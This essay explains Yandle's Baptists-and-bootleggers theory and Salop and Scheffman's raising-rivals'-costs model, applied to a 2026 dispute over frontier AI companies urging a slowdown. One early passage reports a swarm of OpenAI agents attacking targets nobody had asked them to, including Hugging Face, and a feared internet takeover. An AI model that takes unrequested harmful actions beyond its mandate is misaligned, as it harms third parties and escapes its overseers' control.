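# Baptists-and-bootleggers coalitions and raising rivals' costs in AI safety regulation

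## Why calls to slow AI are suspected of serving the companies that make them

Two theories from the economics of regulation, "Baptists and bootleggers" and "raising rivals' costs", help explain why a business might welcome a rule that restricts its own industry. The economist Bruce Yandle argued that a rule has a good chance of passing when it has the support of both "Baptists", who back it on moral or public-interest grounds, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. The Baptists make the public case for the rule, while the bootleggers contribute money and political effort. Steven Salop and David Scheffman, also economists, showed that a firm can gain from a measure that raises costs for every firm in its market, including itself. This happens when the measure burdens competitors so much that the firm gains more from higher prices or a larger market share than it loses to its own added costs.

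Both theories are relevant to a dispute that began in September 2026, when the heads of four of the biggest AI companies said within a single day that AI development should slow down for safety reasons. Critics replied that the first company to call for a slowdown was already in the lead, and that a slowdown might keep it there.

### Freezes, caps, pacing and capture

A frontier developer, which journalists often call a "frontier lab", is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks. The four companies in the September episode were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm was formerly called xAI. The leader is the developer with the strongest model or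 the largest market share, and its rivals are the firms that compete with it, including those yet to enter the market.

People who want to slow these companies down have several rules in mind. A freeze stops every covered developer at its current level, so if one firm's best model scores 100 on some scale of capability and a second firm's scores 80, they stay at 100 and 80. A pause usually means a freeze that somebody expects to end. A cap sets a maximum level of capability or computing power but lets developers below it catch up, so with a cap at 100 the second firm may gain 20 points while the first one waits. A speed limit slows covered developers without stopping them, for instance by making them wait a fixed time between models. Most such rules have a threshold of computing power, spending, revenue or capability, and companies below it are not covered.

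In 2026 the industry settled on the word "pacing", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. Pacing is more an aim than a mechanism, and a cap or a speed limit could serve it. The press has sometimes confused pacing with a pause. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that the four companies had endorsed "a potential pause", although the essay they endorsed ruled out a halt.

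Critics of these companies use the terms "regulatory capture" and "regulatory moat." *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, describes regulatory capture as a company taking control of the people the government has put in charge of enforcing a law that the company cannot repeal. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly which American routes and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major long-distance airline. This gave existing airlines a regulatory moat, which is protection from competition that comes from a rule rather than a better product.

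Regulatory capture means that an industry controls its regulator, while a moat is the protection from competition that a rule gives some firms. An honest legislature can create a moat without any capture by passing a rule that only large firms can afford to obey. In the AI dispute, most people who write "regulatory capture" seem to mean a moat. They are accusing companies of asking for new rules that would shelter them, which is quite different from airlines taking over an existing board.

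### The September proposal

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They turned to the government because, they said, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On a visit to Congress, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the employees' petition "very important". When a reporter asked about talks with the White House on "deceleration", Altman would not use that word but agreed that the industry needed to pace the technology (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*).

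On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two developments had persuaded him that investment in safety was no longer enough. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own over many steps, carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

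Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023, and Amodei thought they made little sense then, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 the models had become a rich source of evidence, and an extra year or two of study could, on this view, greatly reduce the danger. The essay sets out three steps for gaining that time:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access of the kind its own employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
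2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, which is where competition law comes in.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

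The third step includes agreements of varying difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

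Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This can be read sympathetically as the ordinary case for a common rule, since a firm can be careful without losing ground if its competitors have to be careful too. It also invites suspicion, because the leading firm has the most commercial advantage to preserve.

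Amodei's essay drew support the day it appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). It was published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk quoted it with the words "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

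Altman's support had limits too. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman wrote that AI progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be, because safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs" that were worth accepting. The article also reports that OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a company outside the four, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

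Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was more specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among Amodei's principles for legislation. Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes that phrase and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. So some of the people most worried about AI think Anthropic is asking for too little.

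### The charge that the front-runner was asking

David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, voiced the suspicion late that Saturday night, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Olson reports the economic argument behind the dare, which Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had each made several times: frontier labs that broker a slowdown themselves could lock in their lead. Advocates of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, feared that a government trying to make a slowdown work might restrict the cheap Chinese models that some American companies use. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese start-ups, and China seemed unlikely to join a slowdown.

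Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, made the fullest version of the case from the opposite political direction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and was preparing to go public after two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf believes that Amodei means what the essay says, but objects that the plan "amounts to a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", since the government would impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission use their existing powers more aggressively.

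Karpf's second complaint, that embedded evaluators would be weak, is in tension with the first. Karpf argues that they could not force a company to do anything unless the government backed them with the threat of heavy fines, and that if they were paid far less than the company's engineers, they would soon apply for jobs there. That may well be right. But evaluators who cannot make Anthropic do anything cannot make its rivals do anything either, so requiring them would do little to protect Anthropic from competition. A smaller firm would have to provide some paperwork and office space. The requirement would become a serious burden on rivals in the version Karpf thinks worth having, in which the state enforces it.

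Like Karpf, Timothy Noah criticizes both sides. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), he calls Donald Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People who wanted less regulation than Amodei was proposing thus made the same accusation as people who wanted more.

Karpf's evidence that Anthropic was winning is commercial: the company's profits, its planned share sale, and its claim to investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Olson adds that the sale was expected to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. These figures show that the company was doing extremely well, but they do not establish how far ahead its models were. The effect of a freeze or a cap depends on the size of that lead.

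### Motive and incidence

The dispute confuses why someone wants a rule with who ends up bearing its cost, whatever its drafters intended. Economists call the second the rule's incidence.

Some critics wrote only about motive. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) tells readers to treat the chief executives' apocalyptic talk as "a misdirection play". Even if this is entirely true, the rules in question could still burden Anthropic most. In remarks that Olson quotes, the investor Gavin Baker separated motive from effect, saying that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business in the long run.

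The economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is normal for the people who run these companies to have both selfish and altruistic motives. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI, so each sincerely believes the world is safest if his own company wins. Both motives then lead to the same actions, so an observer cannot tell from the actions which motive is at work. Karpf draws nearly the reverse conclusion in the newsletter note *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), writing that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Karpf's evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. This test is shaky, because Altman did delay OpenAI's sale, citing safety work, yet Karpf rates him the less sincere of the two.

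Sacks's dare has a similar weakness. It treats a company's refusal to slow down on its own as proof of bad faith, but a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also refuse if it expected competitors to take its customers. The 1,386 employees described this predicament in July. A company in that position would ask for a rule that bound everyone, but so would a company that wanted to keep out competitors.

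Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has compiled the strongest evidence that the warnings are sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander adds that the executives now giving these warnings also gave them before they had AI companies. This makes it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to win support for regulation. It does not answer the second question, because a rule that addresses a real danger still burdens somebody, and in Yandle's theory the Baptists are sincere anyway.

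Whom a law would burden is a separate question from why someone supports it, as the case of embedded evaluators shows. When Amodei published the essay, Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would have added little to its own burden but something to every other developer's. Within days OpenAI made the same promise. The extra burden of such a law would then have fallen mainly on the developers that had promised nothing, though Amodei's reasons for wanting the law had not changed.

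The endorsements from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are weak evidence against the suspicion that the plan would hurt them and spare Anthropic, since they would have had reason to object to such a plan. But agreeing on a weekend, before anyone had defined the rule, committed them to little. The four companies might also expect to gain together at the expense of companies further behind. Zuckerberg's opposition fits that reading, although ABC News also describes him as simply more optimistic about AI.

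Companies may also have called for a slowdown because they expected something stricter otherwise. Members of Congress were pressing to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A leading company facing that threat might prefer no rule to a speed limit, and a speed limit to a ban. It would then have reason to campaign for the speed limit to reduce its losses, even if the limit cost it more than it cost its rivals.

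## How moralists and profit-seekers come to back the same rule

Yandle developed his theory to explain something that had puzzled him in government. In 1976 he left his university to join the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and other federal bodies. He already knew of many costly rules that did little good. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single plant-wide target would have achieved the same reduction far more cheaply. Yandle thought regulators wrote such rules because nobody had taught them economics, and he was ready to teach them.

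Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an article from his time as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, reports that many of the regulators knew quite a bit of economics. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some were afraid he would manage to get rid of them.

So Yandle stopped assuming that regulators were trying and failing to keep society's costs down. Perhaps they were limiting their own problems, which include making mistakes, enforcing rules, and annoying legislators whose districts depend on the affected industry. A simple rule that treats everyone alike leaves fewer decisions to get wrong, and inspectors can easily tell who is breaking it. It also has what Yandle calls "a false ring of fairness". On this view, requiring an equal cut at every smokestack is a sensible choice for the people who have to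 enforce it.

Companies and unions want protection from competition, new technology and losses. A carefully drafted rule can give them that protection while the public believes the rule serves only the public interest.

### Sunday closing laws

Yandle's example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

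Politicians need money and organized support to win elections, and a small group with a lot at stake is good at providing both. But no politician can defend a law by explaining that it will enrich bootleggers, so the bootleggers need the Baptists to provide a moral argument for it.

Yandle stated the theory more strongly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that lasting "social" regulation, meaning rules on matters such as health, safety and the environment, comes about when both groups demand it. Neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone. He added that the Baptists watch for violations after the law passes, so the bootleggers can rely on them to help enforce the restriction they profit from.

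The theory builds on the work of the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Sam Peltzman later added that no single group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance competing demands. Yandle calls his own theory a footnote to theirs. Stigler and Peltzman explain which groups get their way, and Yandle explains how public-interest arguments help them do it.

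### What can unsettle a rule

Yandle expects a rule to stay once it is in place, because it came out of a hard political fight and the winners will defend it. A reformer might manage to cut the paperwork, which saves regulators and companies effort, but any larger change takes something away from someone. Yandle lists four changes that can shift the demand for a rule.

New technology can turn a firm's protection into a handicap. AT&T had a monopoly on telephone service by wire, but the rules that came with it kept the company out of newer fields, opened up by microwaves, computers and satellites, that came to look more profitable. Populations can also move or grow until an old pattern of production costs more than the protection is worth. The prices of labor, materials or capital can change unexpectedly. Trucking rules involved roundabout routes and empty return trips, which became much more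 expensive when energy prices rose. Voters and consumers can also learn from scholars or the press that a rule costs them more than it gives them.

The first three changes mostly work by changing the bootlegger's mind, and only the last depends on the public. AI changes so fast that a company could plausibly win a favorable rule and want it repealed a few years later. But a general dislike of regulation is not enough to make companies give up a particular rule. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on her time in government, finds that companies generally favor less regulation, yet coalitions of Baptists and bootleggers often form to oppose the repeal of individual rules.

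### The bootlegger cares about the details

The most useful addition in Yandle's 1999 article is that bootleggers usually endorse the details of a rule, while Baptists may care most about the broad principle. A ban on Sunday drinking might please a Baptist, but it would threaten a bootlegger's customers as well as his competitors. A heavy tax on Sunday sales would also discourage drinking, but it would leave the bars open. Lawmakers instead banned legal sales on Sundays, the only one of the three rules that gives the bootlegger a day without legal competition.

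This suggests testing the theory by looking at which rule lawmakers choose when several would serve the same moral purpose. If the theory is right, they should tend to choose the one that profits the bootlegger, even if it serves that purpose less well. The mere existence of a rule is weak evidence either way. In the AI dispute, someone worried about safety might accept a freeze, a cap or a speed limit, while a leading developer could strongly prefer one over the others.

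Yandle's signs of a Baptists-and-bootleggers coalition include rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, tougher requirements for new plants than for existing ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing businesses. His best example is the 1977 amendment of the Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. A limit on emissions would have let a plant comply by burning cleaner coal from the western states. The scrubber rule removed much of the reason to do so, and interest groups tied to high-sulfur eastern coal celebrated it, as did most environmental groups.

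According to Yandle's own account, regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce, so a crude rule may owe nothing to a bootlegger. An inspector can see whether a plant has a scrubber, for example. Tougher standards for new plants are better evidence of a bootlegger's influence, since two standards are harder to administer than one. But they may also have another explanation. A reader commenting on Econlib (2014) suggested that rules may fall on new sources of pollution because no vested interest exists yet to oppose them.

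### How far the two sides cooperate

Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, expanded the theory in a 2014 book, also called *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which uses both terms broadly. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists cause economic losses* quotes the definitions. A bootlegger takes political action "in pursuit of narrow economic gains", and a Baptist group acts from "an avowed higher moral purpose" or a desire to serve the public. The word "avowed" means that the second definition includes people who only profess the purpose.

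The book describes four ways the two sides can relate to each other, including covert, cooperative and coordinated forms. In the covert form, the bootlegger uses the Baptist's moral arguments. Brian Sloboda's review of the book (2017) gives the example of an industry that asks for import restrictions to protect consumers from shoddy foreign goods. In the cooperative form, the two sides join forces, as large retailers, insurers, unions and health-care activists did in support of the Affordable Care Act. In the coordinated form, a political leader brings them together. Bill Clinton did this when he united the housing industry and home-ownership activists to press for changes in lending standards.

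Accounts of the remaining form, the noncooperative one, differ. According to the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015), the two sides pursue the same goal separately. Sloboda instead describes a split within one side that leads a faction to ally with the other, as when firms with a new technology join campaigners against firms that use an older one. Companies in the same industry seldom all share the same interests, so a rule that one welcomes may be aimed at another.

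Moralists and profit-seekers can often end up backing the same rule without coordinating. Boudreaux and Meiners, in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), call the combination of reformers and special interests "often unintentional". Evidence that a company benefits from a campaign therefore doesn't show that the campaigners are insincere. The company may still be acting out of self-interest even if it never spoke to them.

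### Evidence from Sunday laws and dry counties

Price and Yandle (1987), in *Labor markets and sunday closing laws*, used social and economic characteristics of the American states to predict which states had Sunday closing laws in 1970 and 1984. Union membership made a law more likely, though less so in 1984. Women's participation in the labor market made a law less likely, and this effect was stronger in 1984.

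This result fits Yandle's idea that a changing population can unsettle an old rule. Perhaps unions wanted a guaranteed day off, and women with jobs needed another day for shopping. But unions and working women don't closely resemble the bootleggers and Baptists of the story. The result supports the general view that economic interests help determine which laws survive, a view Stigler could have accepted just as easily. It does not show that a law needs both a moral supporter and a self-interested one.

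A closer test comes from Arkansas, where each county can vote on whether to allow alcohol sales. Jeremy Horpedahl, in the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions* (2021), found that actual Baptists and legal liquor stores in neighboring "wet" counties both worked against legalization in "dry" ones. The stores did not want new competitors. Since 1993, a vote on legalization has required signatures from 38% of a county's registered voters. Turnout is rarely above 50%, so a petition that reaches the ballot is almost certain to win. Opponents therefore do best by challenging signatures in court, which takes money.

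In 2008, two committees fought a proposal to allow alcohol sales in Sharp County, Arkansas. One, funded mainly by churches, raised about $18,000. The other raised $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the Missouri border. Together they spent 94.5% of their money on legal fees, and the state's Supreme Court rejected enough signatures to keep the proposal off the ballot. A member of the church group insisted that it would never have taken alcohol money. Four years later, the liquor stores stayed out and the churches lost the vote, having raised $11,000 and spent most of it on advertising and none on lawyers.

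The pattern held elsewhere. Eleven counties legalized alcohol sales in the years after 2006, and in ten of them the liquor stores had organized no opposition or raised very little money. The exception was Saline County, where they raised $157,500 but faced a campaign with more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart. In Faulkner County, liquor stores spent $280,000 to stop a petition. For the dry side, the local newspaper interviewed a pastor who ran the Baptist college, and the coverage did not mention the stores' donations.

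This is good evidence that Baptists tend to lose without bootleggers, but much weaker evidence that bootleggers need Baptists. Religious opposition was common whether or not the liquor stores joined in, and mostly the money varied. The stores may also have chosen to fight where they expected to win. Horpedahl cannot explain why they gave up on Sharp County in 2012.

### Whether anything could refute the theory

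Almost every rule makes money for somebody, so a determined critic can nearly always find a bootlegger. Use of the label has also broadened over the years. Yandle applied it to the European Union for its position on the Kyoto climate agreement, and Dwight Lee, in the Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* (2015), applies it to the Environmental Protection Agency. The covert form does not require a separate Baptist. Yandle wrote that once people understand the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere". He meant this as a point in the theory's favor, but if it fits every case, it can't explain any of them.

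The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites research finding little change in fatal road accidents in states that repealed their Sunday alcohol bans, and takes the bans' apparent uselessness as a sign of bootlegger influence. This inference is risky because a useless law can survive through habit or religious feeling. Showing that bootleggers were behind it would require evidence that they lobbied for it, or at least that they profited from it.

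Before Yandle, Posner (1974) pointed out in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that railroads had supported the first federal law regulating them and that AT&T had sought state regulation of telephones. He did not think this disproved the older view that regulation serves the public, since other groups had backed the same laws. He also objected that the theory of capture could not predict which side an agency would take when it regulated competing industries, such as railroads, truckers and barge lines. The same objection applies to saying that AI companies want regulation without specifying which companies and which regulation.

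A defender of Yandle can reply that the theory does make predictions when stated precisely. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019) tried to do this in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, reasoning that companies risk a public scandal when they lobby for their own benefit and that a moral argument lowers the risk. They therefore expected political spending to have more effect on social regulation, where moral arguments are plentiful, than on "economic" regulation of matters such as prices and output. They compared lobbying and campaign contributions with the amount of federal regulation aimed at each of 29 industries between 1998 and 2012, and found the difference they expected.

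They admit that the causation could run the other way, with companies lobbying because new rules threaten them, but argue that the correlation would partly support their theory even then. This gives the theory too much credit, because a company that spends money to fend off a safety rule is not a bootlegger. The prediction about the form of rules is a stricter test, because a critic must name the alternative rule, show that it would have served the public purpose as well, and show who gained from its rejection.

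### Simpler explanations for Sunday closing

There is surprisingly little evidence for the story that gave the theory its name. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague of Yandle's, writes in Boudreaux and Meiners's volume that he was disappointed to find only a passing reference to the history when he reread the 1983 article. The idea came from Yandle's youth in Georgia, where people commonly said that bootleggers supported the churches' campaigns. The Arkansas findings make the claim more believable, but they come from a later period and concern legal shops.

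Bootleggers may not be needed to explain the form of the law either. The same commenter on Econlib suggested that lawmakers restricted the sale of alcohol rather than its consumption because a ban on consumption would cost more to enforce. This is persuasive, as the police can check a bar far more easily than a kitchen, and Yandle himself says regulators like rules that are easy to enforce.

Sunday closing in general may even have a public benefit unrelated to religion. Burda and Weil, in *Blue Laws*, note that people often enjoy free time more when others are free too. No shop can arrange this by closing alone, so a common closing day might make people better off. Using data from the American states, they found that Sunday closing laws reduced employment but had no significant effect on retail prices. The lost jobs are a real harm, but the finding on prices gives little support to the suspicion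 that shops used the laws to charge more.

### Bad company and good rules

Even proof that a coalition backed a rule would not show that the rule is bad. Lee argues that governments tend to undersupply things like clean air and national defense because citizens benefit whether or not they lobby for them. Companies that profit from environmental rules or weapons contracts have a stronger reason to lobby. Their lobbying gets the public more of what it wants, though in a form that costs more and works less well than it should. Lee concludes that nobody can say in advance whether the public ends up with more or less clean air as a result.

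If Yandle is right that lasting rules need both kinds of support, then good and bad rules alike need a bootlegger, and we learn even less about a rule's merits from finding one. A company profiting from an AI safety law would then be a reason to read the law's details closely, but hardly a reason to reject it.

The AI case also differs from the Sunday story because a frontier developer that asks for a slowdown would have to obey it. A bootlegger was already breaking the law, so the closing rule put no new limits on him. The nearest case in Yandle's 1999 article is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the Pacific Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the same effort closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices soared, and in early 1992 the company's quarterly earnings rose 81% from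 a year earlier, to $86.6 million, an increase The Wall Street Journal credited to the owl's protection. Weyerhaeuser gained more from the higher price of lumber than it lost on the trees it could not cut, and Salop and Scheffman worked out when a firm can expect that to happen.

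## When a firm gains from raising its rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) wrote *Raising Rivals' Costs* about antitrust, the law that protects competition. They examined how a large firm could hurt its competitors without cutting its prices.

At the time, the tactic most often suspected was predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until its rivals give up and then raises its price. The predator sells more than its victim, so it loses money faster, and it earns nothing back until the victim has gone. Raising the victim's costs avoids most of these problems. A rival with higher costs sells less almost immediately, so the predator can charge more or take a larger share of the market even if the rival never leaves. The predator also doesn't need large cash reserves. Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the predator almost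 nothing. A threat to seek such a standard is also believable, because carrying it out is profitable and may be hard to reverse.

Salop and Scheffman discuss regulation as only one of several ways to raise rivals' costs. Their more general paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), lists exclusive contracts, advertising wars and lobbying for rules that put rivals at a disadvantage. It also mentions the Lorain Journal, a newspaper that sold advertising space only to advertisers who bought none from a competing radio station.

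A firm has a clear reason to want its rivals' costs to rise. It is harder to see that the firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs as well. Scheffman and Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, call this "obvious" in retrospect, but the first results took months of work.

### Deriving the condition

Salop and Scheffman imagine a market where one large firm, the leader, sells the same product as many small rivals, which economists call a competitive fringe. Each rival is a price-taker: it is too small to affect the price, so it produces until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. The leader can therefore work out how much customers will buy and how much the fringe will sell at any price. The difference is the leader's residual demand, and the leader sets the price that earns it the most profit given that demand.

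Suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Some of the fringe's output is no longer profitable at the old price, so the fringe sells less. Some of its customers turn to the leader, which can then sell more at the old price or the same amount at a higher one. The simplest way to check whether the leader gains is to hold its output constant and see how much the price rises.

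Write D(p) for the quantity customers buy at price p, and S for the quantity the fringe supplies. If the rule adds m to the fringe's marginal cost, the fringe supplies at price p what it used to supply at p − m. The leader's sales are then

x = D(p) − S(p − m).

Let m rise by a small amount Δm and the price by Δp. Customers buy less because the price is higher, and the reduction is |D′|Δp, where |D′| is the steepness with which demand falls as the price rises. The fringe's costs have gone up by more than the price, so it supplies less, and the reduction is S′(Δm − Δp), where S′ is the steepness of its supply. The leader's sales stay the same only if these two reductions are equal:

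|D′|Δp = S′(Δm − Δp), which gives Δp = Δm × S′ / (S′ + |D′|).

It is more convenient to use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. Call the size of the demand elasticity ε, the fringe's supply elasticity εs and the leader's market share σ. The fringe then has a share of 1 − σ, and the fraction becomes

θ = (1 − σ)εs / ((1 − σ)εs + ε).

So the price rises by θ times the increase in the rivals' marginal cost. The leader's profit is its output multiplied by the gap between the price and its average cost, and its output has not changed. It therefore gains if

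θ × (rise in rivals' marginal cost) > (rise in leader's average cost).

Since θ is below one, the price rises by less than the rivals' extra cost. The leader therefore gains only if its own extra cost is smaller than its rivals', and θ determines how much smaller it must be.

Take a market where customers buy 100 units at a price of 100, and the leader sells 40 of them, so σ = 0.4. If the elasticity of demand ε is 1 and the fringe's elasticity of supply εs is 2, θ is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545. A rule that adds 10 to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the price by about 5.45. The fringe's sales drop from 60 units to about 54.5, while the leader still sells 40. If the rule also adds 4 to the leader's average cost, the leader earns about 1.45 more on each unit, or about 58 in total, but if it adds 6, the leader loses about 22 in total.

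With ε = 3, customers are much more willing to stop buying, so θ falls to 0.29. The price rises by only 2.9, and the leader loses in both cases.

The last column of this table also gives the largest increase in its own average cost that the leader could absorb at constant output.

| Change from the first example | σ | ε | εs | θ | Price rise when rivals' marginal cost rises by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
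| None | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Customers more sensitive to price | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Customers less sensitive to price | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Rivals slow to change their output | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Leader with a much larger share | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 2.9 |

The last row shows that a leader with 80% of the market gets a smaller price rise than one with 40%, because the rule disrupts fewer rival sales.

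Salop and Scheffman's later paper lists inelastic fringe supply among the things that make the strategy more likely to be profitable. The fourth row seems to contradict this because the two results hold different things constant. The later paper fixes how much output the fringe withdraws at the old price, and a fringe that responds weakly to price restores little of that output when the price rises. In the table, the fixed quantity is how much the rule adds to marginal cost, so a fringe that responds weakly withdraws little output to begin with. For a regulation, the added cost is usually easier to estimate than the withdrawn output, so θ is the more practical guide.

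Scheffman and Higgins note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A leader that would lose at its old output might still gain after adjusting it. In the numerical example, this makes no difference if the demand and supply curves are straight lines and the leader's marginal cost is constant.

### Higher wages in the coal mines

The classic example of a firm raising its own costs to hurt its rivals is the *Pennington* case, in which a large coal producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. The economist Oliver Williamson explained in 1968 why an employer might want this. The big mines relied heavily on machinery and the small ones on labor, so the same wage increase added more to the cost of a small mine's coal.

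Suppose a small mine needs two hours of labor to produce a ton of coal and a large one needs one hour. If wages rise by 5 an hour, the small mine's cost per ton rises by 10 and the large mine's by 5. With θ at 0.55, the price per ton rises by about 5.5, so the large mine gains slightly from the wage increase. If the large mine needed 1.2 hours per ton, its cost would rise by 6 and it would lose money on the change. In general, the large mine gains when its labor per ton, as a fraction of the small mine's, is below θ.

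Making an input in-house can have the same effect as using less of it. Salop and Scheffman describe a firm that makes some of its own supply of an input while its rivals buy all of theirs. When the market price of the input goes up, the firm pays more only for the part it buys. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, so a general rise in chip prices might hurt it less than it would hurt a developer that buys all its chips from Nvidia.

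### Costs that do not depend on output

A fixed cost, such as the fee for a yearly audit, does not depend on how much a firm sells, so it does not affect whether one more unit is worth producing. A price-taking rival that stays in business therefore supplies as much as before, and the price does not change. In the formula, θ multiplies the rise in the rivals' marginal cost, which is zero here, so the leader pays for its own audit without gaining from a higher price.

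The leader can still gain if the fee makes a rival leave the market or stops one from entering. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, analyze this in a market of identical firms, one of which can raise every firm's fixed costs.

A numerical example illustrates their result. In the standard Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. With a straight-line demand curve, each firm's profit before fixed costs might be 36 if it is alone in the market, 16 if there are two firms, 9 if there are three and 5.76 if there are four. If each firm has fixed costs of 6, three firms can survive and earn 3 each, but a fourth would lose money. If one of the three then gets a rule passed that raises every firm's fixed costs to 9, three firms can no longer make a profit. One leaves, and the remaining two earn 7 each.

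The firm behind the rule has more than doubled its profit, although its costs rose as much as every other firm's. It would have gained even if its fixed costs had risen to 12. If it could raise every firm's fixed costs to 16, it would be the only firm left in the market and would earn a profit of 20.

This works because each exit raises the gross profit of each surviving firm by more than the one before. Going from four firms to three adds 3.24, from three to two adds 7, and from two to one adds 20. Hviid and Olczak show that whenever profits follow this pattern, as they do in most models with a few large firms, a firm gains by raising fixed costs just enough to remove one competitor, provided it stays in the market itself.

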